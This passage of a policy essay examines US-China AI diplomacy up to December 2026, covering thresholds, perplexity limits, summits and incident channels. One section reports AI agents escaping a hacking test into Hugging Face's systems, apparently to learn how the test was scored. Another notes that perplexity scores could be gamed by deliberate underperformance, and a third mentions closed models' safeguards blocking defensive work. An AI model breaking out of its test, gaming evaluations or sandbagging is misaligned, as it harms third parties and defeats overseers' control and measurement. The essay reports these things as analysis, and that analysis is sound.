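Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020). In American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, people who worried more about automation had more negative views of immigrants. In an experiment, automation also led participants to discriminate more against immigrants when choosing whom to lay off. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found a similar pattern in elections. In 13 western European countries, people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right.

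The results may differ because people saw the machines differently. Robots can make foreigners seem closer by reminding people what humans have in common, but if robots take jobs, foreigners become competitors for those that remain. This explanation is plausible, but it does not fully resolve the contradiction, because Jackson and colleagues' first study also measured anxiety about robot workers.

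People can also side with a machine against other humans. Marlena Fraune, Selma Šabanović and Eliot Smith (2017) had mixed teams of people and robots compete. Players generally preferred humans to robots, but they treated the robots on their own team better than the humans on the other. This is a reason to doubt that AI will unite nations. Americans may think of American AI as a teammate, and Trump's talk of winning encourages them to.

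### Can anyone state a danger line?

Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's games cooperated reliably only when they knew the threshold for disaster. Several groups have tried to define such a threshold for AI, but they measure very different things.

Shanghai AI Laboratory judges danger by a model's abilities. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger in each of seven risk areas. None of the 18 models it tested had crossed a red line, and none had crossed even a yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research that runs out of control. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. Models have advanced greatly since those tests in July 2025, so the scores are out of date. But biological risk is still hard to measure, because a test may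 show that a model knows dangerous facts without showing how much it would help a terrorist in a laboratory. Knight and Singer suggest measuring that help through studies in secure laboratories, using harmless substitutes.

Governments have tended to use computing power, which is easier to count. The GCSP commentary describes a rough consensus around models whose training takes between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. South Korea's AI law and China's TC260 have reference points near the lower figure, and an American bill drafted in June 2026 would set a comparable one. But these figures mark the systems that deserve closer inspection, not the point where people would lose control. The upper figure is ten times the lower one, and each year better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. According to the commentary, governments would have to keep reviewing any such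 limit.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a true ceiling, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggest measuring AI ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

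A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If three words in a row had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty equaled that of a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity on the same text.

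The measure is attractive because it gives one number for any model and does not depend on a list of feared abilities. Prediction also draws on almost everything a model knows, since guessing the next line of a proof or a chemistry paper takes some understanding of the subject. But setting limits in terms of human ability would require measuring people on the same scale. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried this in 1951 by having a person guess the next letter of English texts, and could only narrow the result to a range whose top was twice its bottom.

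Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. The measure is also easy to manipulate. For example, a company could train a model on text like the test, or make its official version predict text slightly less accurately than it could.

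Kaplan's most serious objection is that a cap on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful results. That training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the model could become more powerful while staying under the cap. Rendall and colleagues trace the danger of losing control partly to this kind of training, so a badly chosen limit could push developers towards the danger it was meant to prevent.

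A limit based on several measures would be harder to evade but also harder to negotiate. Any of these measures would raise the question of inspectors' access to the models. To check perplexity reliably, an inspector would have to run a rival's newest model, perhaps before its release, on text that its developers had never seen. Anthropic could publish its figures within days of a competitor's proposal, but the American and Chinese governments would first have to decide whether to give each other's inspectors access to the models they most want to protect.

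## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have been meeting about the danger from AI since 2023, but they have not agreed on how to measure it or who may inspect a rival's models. The United States and China have attended the same summits, held official talks in Geneva and New York, and promised to keep people in charge of some military decisions. As of early December 2026, no agreement signed by both countries requires either to limit the AI it builds.

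| Step | Written text | What governments promised | Way to check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | To study the risks together | None | More summits and a scientific report |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No joint text | Nothing | None | No second session under Biden |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Matching words in each side's account | Human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons | None | Trump took office two months later |
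| Paris summit, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Broad principles | None | Another summit, in India |
| Trump and Xi in Beijing, May 2026 | Separate announcements | To hold talks on AI | None needed | Talks in September |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | Two similar lists | To meet again by November and open a channel for incidents | None | The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen |
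| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Officials' accounts, with no agreed wording | Undefined "guardrails", and humans in major military decisions | None | Another meeting due in mid-December |

### Summits and promises before 2026

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries that signed the declaration, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They listed problems of control as well as deliberate misuse, so the American and Chinese governments had formally recognised the danger of losing control almost three years before Trump and Xi discussed it. But the signatories promised only to study the risks and meet again. On the second day, Britain, the United States and other friendly governments, but not China, agreed with leading companies on a plan to test new models before release.

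At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would define the thresholds at which an AI system's risks become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit. China attended but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, the French hosts shifted the emphasis to investment, jobs and wide access to AI, and the final statement set no such thresholds. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the meeting that too much regulation could kill the industry, and Britain said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected national security. India hosted the next summit, called the "AI Impact Summit", in February 2026. The word "safety" had been dropped from the title before then.

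The Bletchley summit's most lasting product is a scientific review of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for its first full edition, published in January 2025. The ozone treaty's panels did similar work, but governments had already agreed to use their findings when setting limits, and no AI agreement includes that commitment.

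Biden and Xi also agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI between the United States and China, and delegations from the two countries met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides did not hold a second session before Biden left office.

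In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, so it was China that changed its position. China probably gave up little, since few leaders want to hand such a decision to a machine. No inspector could confirm that either side was keeping the promise, because a computer that only advises a general can look the same from outside as one that acts for him.

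The United Nations General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, an American one on safety and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries. Each government co-sponsored the other's, and neither resolution was binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature that September. The United States signed it, but the treaty concerns human rights and democracy, lets governments exempt national security activities, and does not include China.

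### A warning in July

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House had confirmed the talks only informally by then.

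In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It was a small warning of the kind Reagan's intuition requires, because the agents were acting against their makers' wishes and no rival state had sent them. In Tan's model of an AI race, such warnings change little.

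Some official responses clearly followed from the incident:

- On 4 August the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss a framework for reviewing advanced models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) links the meeting to a series of cases in which models had seemingly gone rogue. The government did not plan to publish the details.
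- On 23 September the UN Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.
- On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026).

The voluntary accord that American companies signed with Trump on 29 September may also belong on this list. All of these except the Security Council session were American responses to an American company's mistake.

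The Security Council session did more to connect the incident with international rules. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's promises and, after that, a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the council that his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team instead fought off the American agents with an open model from China.

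The talks between Washington and Beijing are harder to trace to the break-in, because the two leaders had agreed to them two months before it. By late July, officials were already planning to hold them before Xi's visit in September. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the analyst Paul Triolo expected agreement only on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

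But the incident probably affected what the officials discussed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, and that he named runaway agents first. On Hugging Face, he blamed OpenAI's management and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. That criticism may be fair, but it treats a loss of control as a company's negligence, which a government can deal with at home. Bessent would have had more reason to ask something of Beijing if he had seen it as a danger to both countries.

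### Two versions of one agreement

China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The consultations, which also covered tariffs and a council on trade, gave both sides a regular occasion to meet, but including AI in them may make the AI talks vulnerable if trade relations worsen. American and Soviet negotiators kept nuclear weapons separate from their other disputes to avoid this risk.

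Xi then made a state visit from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has AI as its seventh item. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the main passages of the American list.

| | White House | Chinese government |
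|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI, which it said both leaders had agreed to use | "AI" throughout |
| The dialogue | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel between the two countries | The same |
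| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The American and Chinese accounts match closely enough to show that officials had negotiated the substance. But the White House announced a shared name for the technology that the Chinese government did not use. This difference would matter in a treaty, because inspectors have to know which systems the rules cover, though it does no harm in an exchange of views.

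The lack of a definition of an incident is a more serious problem. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met that test, because an American company's agents had attacked a private platform.

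Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. Trump had told the General Assembly much the same a few days earlier.

### What happened in November

Bessent said in September that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. On the eve of the trip, he said the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

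Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November. Trump told NBC they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). News accounts of the trip describe this conversation but do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, shared testing methods or a working channel. Officials may have met without publicity. If they did not, the two governments missed the first deadline they had set themselves.

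Bessent's account of the meeting contains one more substantial promise. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he spoke only of "major" military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the broader promise but perhaps not the narrower one.

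On either reading, the promise goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But its form is weaker, because both governments included the Lima promise in their published accounts, while Voice of America did not find the Shenzhen promise in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). There would be no agreed text to show a later president, or a Chinese official who remembers the conversation differently.

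Even a written agreement would be difficult to verify. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could measure neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers have begun to interpret what happens inside AI systems, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. For now, Fujimoto and Benz propose confidence-building measures, in which rivals tell each other more about their military systems without agreeing to limit them.

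### Britain's proposal

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he wants to pursue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists the compact's aims as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

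The compact has no agreed text or signatories yet. If governments accepted independent checks, it would include something every summit since Bletchley has lacked. The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes both the United States and China, and a British chair can keep the subject on the agenda for a year. However, Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025.

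In July 2026 China launched a separate group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many poorer countries fear being shut out of AI more than they fear losing control of it, so they would probably be reluctant to join an agreement that only restricted AI.

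### Chips and copied models

The rivalry between the United States and China continued throughout this period. Washington tightened its limits on chip sales to China two weeks before the Bletchley summit, raised tariffs on Chinese semiconductors on the day of the Geneva talks, and tightened the chip limits again about two weeks after Lima.

In 2026 the dispute spread from chips to AI models. In a memo shortly before the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists the memo alongside new sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries. On 8 September, 12 days before the first round of talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation, according to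 The Next Web (September 2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, Reuters (November 2026) reports. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again. The new limits also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms were ordering few of them. He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published before the meeting,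 had already accused Washington of preaching cooperation while restricting exports.

### A start, or talk that costs nothing

Supporters of the talks can point out that neither government walked away. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, yet in 2026 it kept discussing AI despite an accusation of theft and new chip controls. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Both sides may also have reasons other than fear to keep talking. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses from the talks. Beijing presumably hopes to learn similar things, and looser chip controls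 were one of Xi's main requests in September.

A sceptic could reply that the talks survived because they contained no commitments to abandon. Neither government has delayed a model, opened a laboratory to outsiders or given up a chip rule for an AI agreement. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the September meeting left Taiwan and the technology contest unresolved. The talks' survival is therefore weak evidence of commitment, just as high compliance with an undemanding treaty is.

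No promise on AI that the United States and China have agreed since 2023 has clearly changed what either government would have done, so the sceptics have the better case on the agreements so far. The talks still have some value, though. The nuclear hotline didn't limit weapons either, and governments found it worth keeping. A timely alert could stop one side from mistaking the other's runaway AI system for a deliberate attack.

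The channel's value therefore depends on whether a government would use it when doing so was embarrassing. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an agent that began attacking foreign banks, a prompt warning would help the United States defend itself. But it might also bring tighter chip limits, much as South Africa's report of the Omicron variant brought travel restrictions. Neither September list includes a promise that a government giving warning will be spared retaliation, and such a promise would be easy to add.

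It is also too early to call any of this durable. The current dialogue began about six months ago, and both leaders who agreed to it are still in office. The Geneva talks did not continue after their first session.

### Proposals for going further

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries exchange technical good practice on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures rather than negotiate. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, a lesson they draw from the failure in Geneva.

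This proposal is the most likely to survive the next dispute because it keeps the disputed issues out of the talks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* similarly describes the trade board set up in May as a way to manage disputes while avoiding the hardest ones. The drawback is that Beijing most wants to discuss chips. If China sees no prospect of movement on them, it may again send diplomats with little to contribute on safety.

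The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a far more ambitious proposal in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They consider AI disarmament hopeless because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses its medical and economic benefits. However, a model is computer code, and one country can copy it to another for almost nothing. If each side always had the other's best model, neither could win the race.

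Promises to share models would not be credible, because a government could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the United States and China to merge two of their most successful companies into one laboratory, which they jokingly call OpenSeek, after OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it until it had more computing power than any competitor and could hire the best researchers from both countries. The laboratory would produce one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models about equally, since a country with few chips could make little use of even a great model.

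The plan would address the temptation to race more directly than any summit has. In Tan's model, sharing the prize with the loser is one of the few remedies that work once a race has begun. A joint laboratory might also continue after fear of AI faded, because both countries would still want its products. NATO's headquarters and joint planning outlasted the Soviet Union for a similar reason.

Still, the plan does not solve the secrecy problem it is meant to solve. A government could contribute to the joint laboratory while running a hidden one that used everything its engineers learned there. The joint laboratory would stay ahead only if the secret project had far fewer chips, and confirming that would require inspections that the two sides have never managed to negotiate. Another problem is that private companies lead AI development, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, so Washington would have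 to outspend its own firms or force them to take part.

The effect on safety is also uncertain. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful because neither country would fear falling behind the other. But the arrangement would work only if the laboratory remained the best in the world, so its managers would still feel pressure from every other company and country. If they lost control of a system, the most capable AI in existence would already be running in both countries.

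Politics is a more immediate obstacle. Goldstein and Salib write that the only downside of their plan is "giving up a shot at ruling the world", which is what many advocates of the race want most. The plan would also have Washington share its best models, and roughly half of the computing power to run them, with a government whose companies it accuses of stealing them. In November 2026 Washington was trying to stop those companies from even renting American chips abroad.
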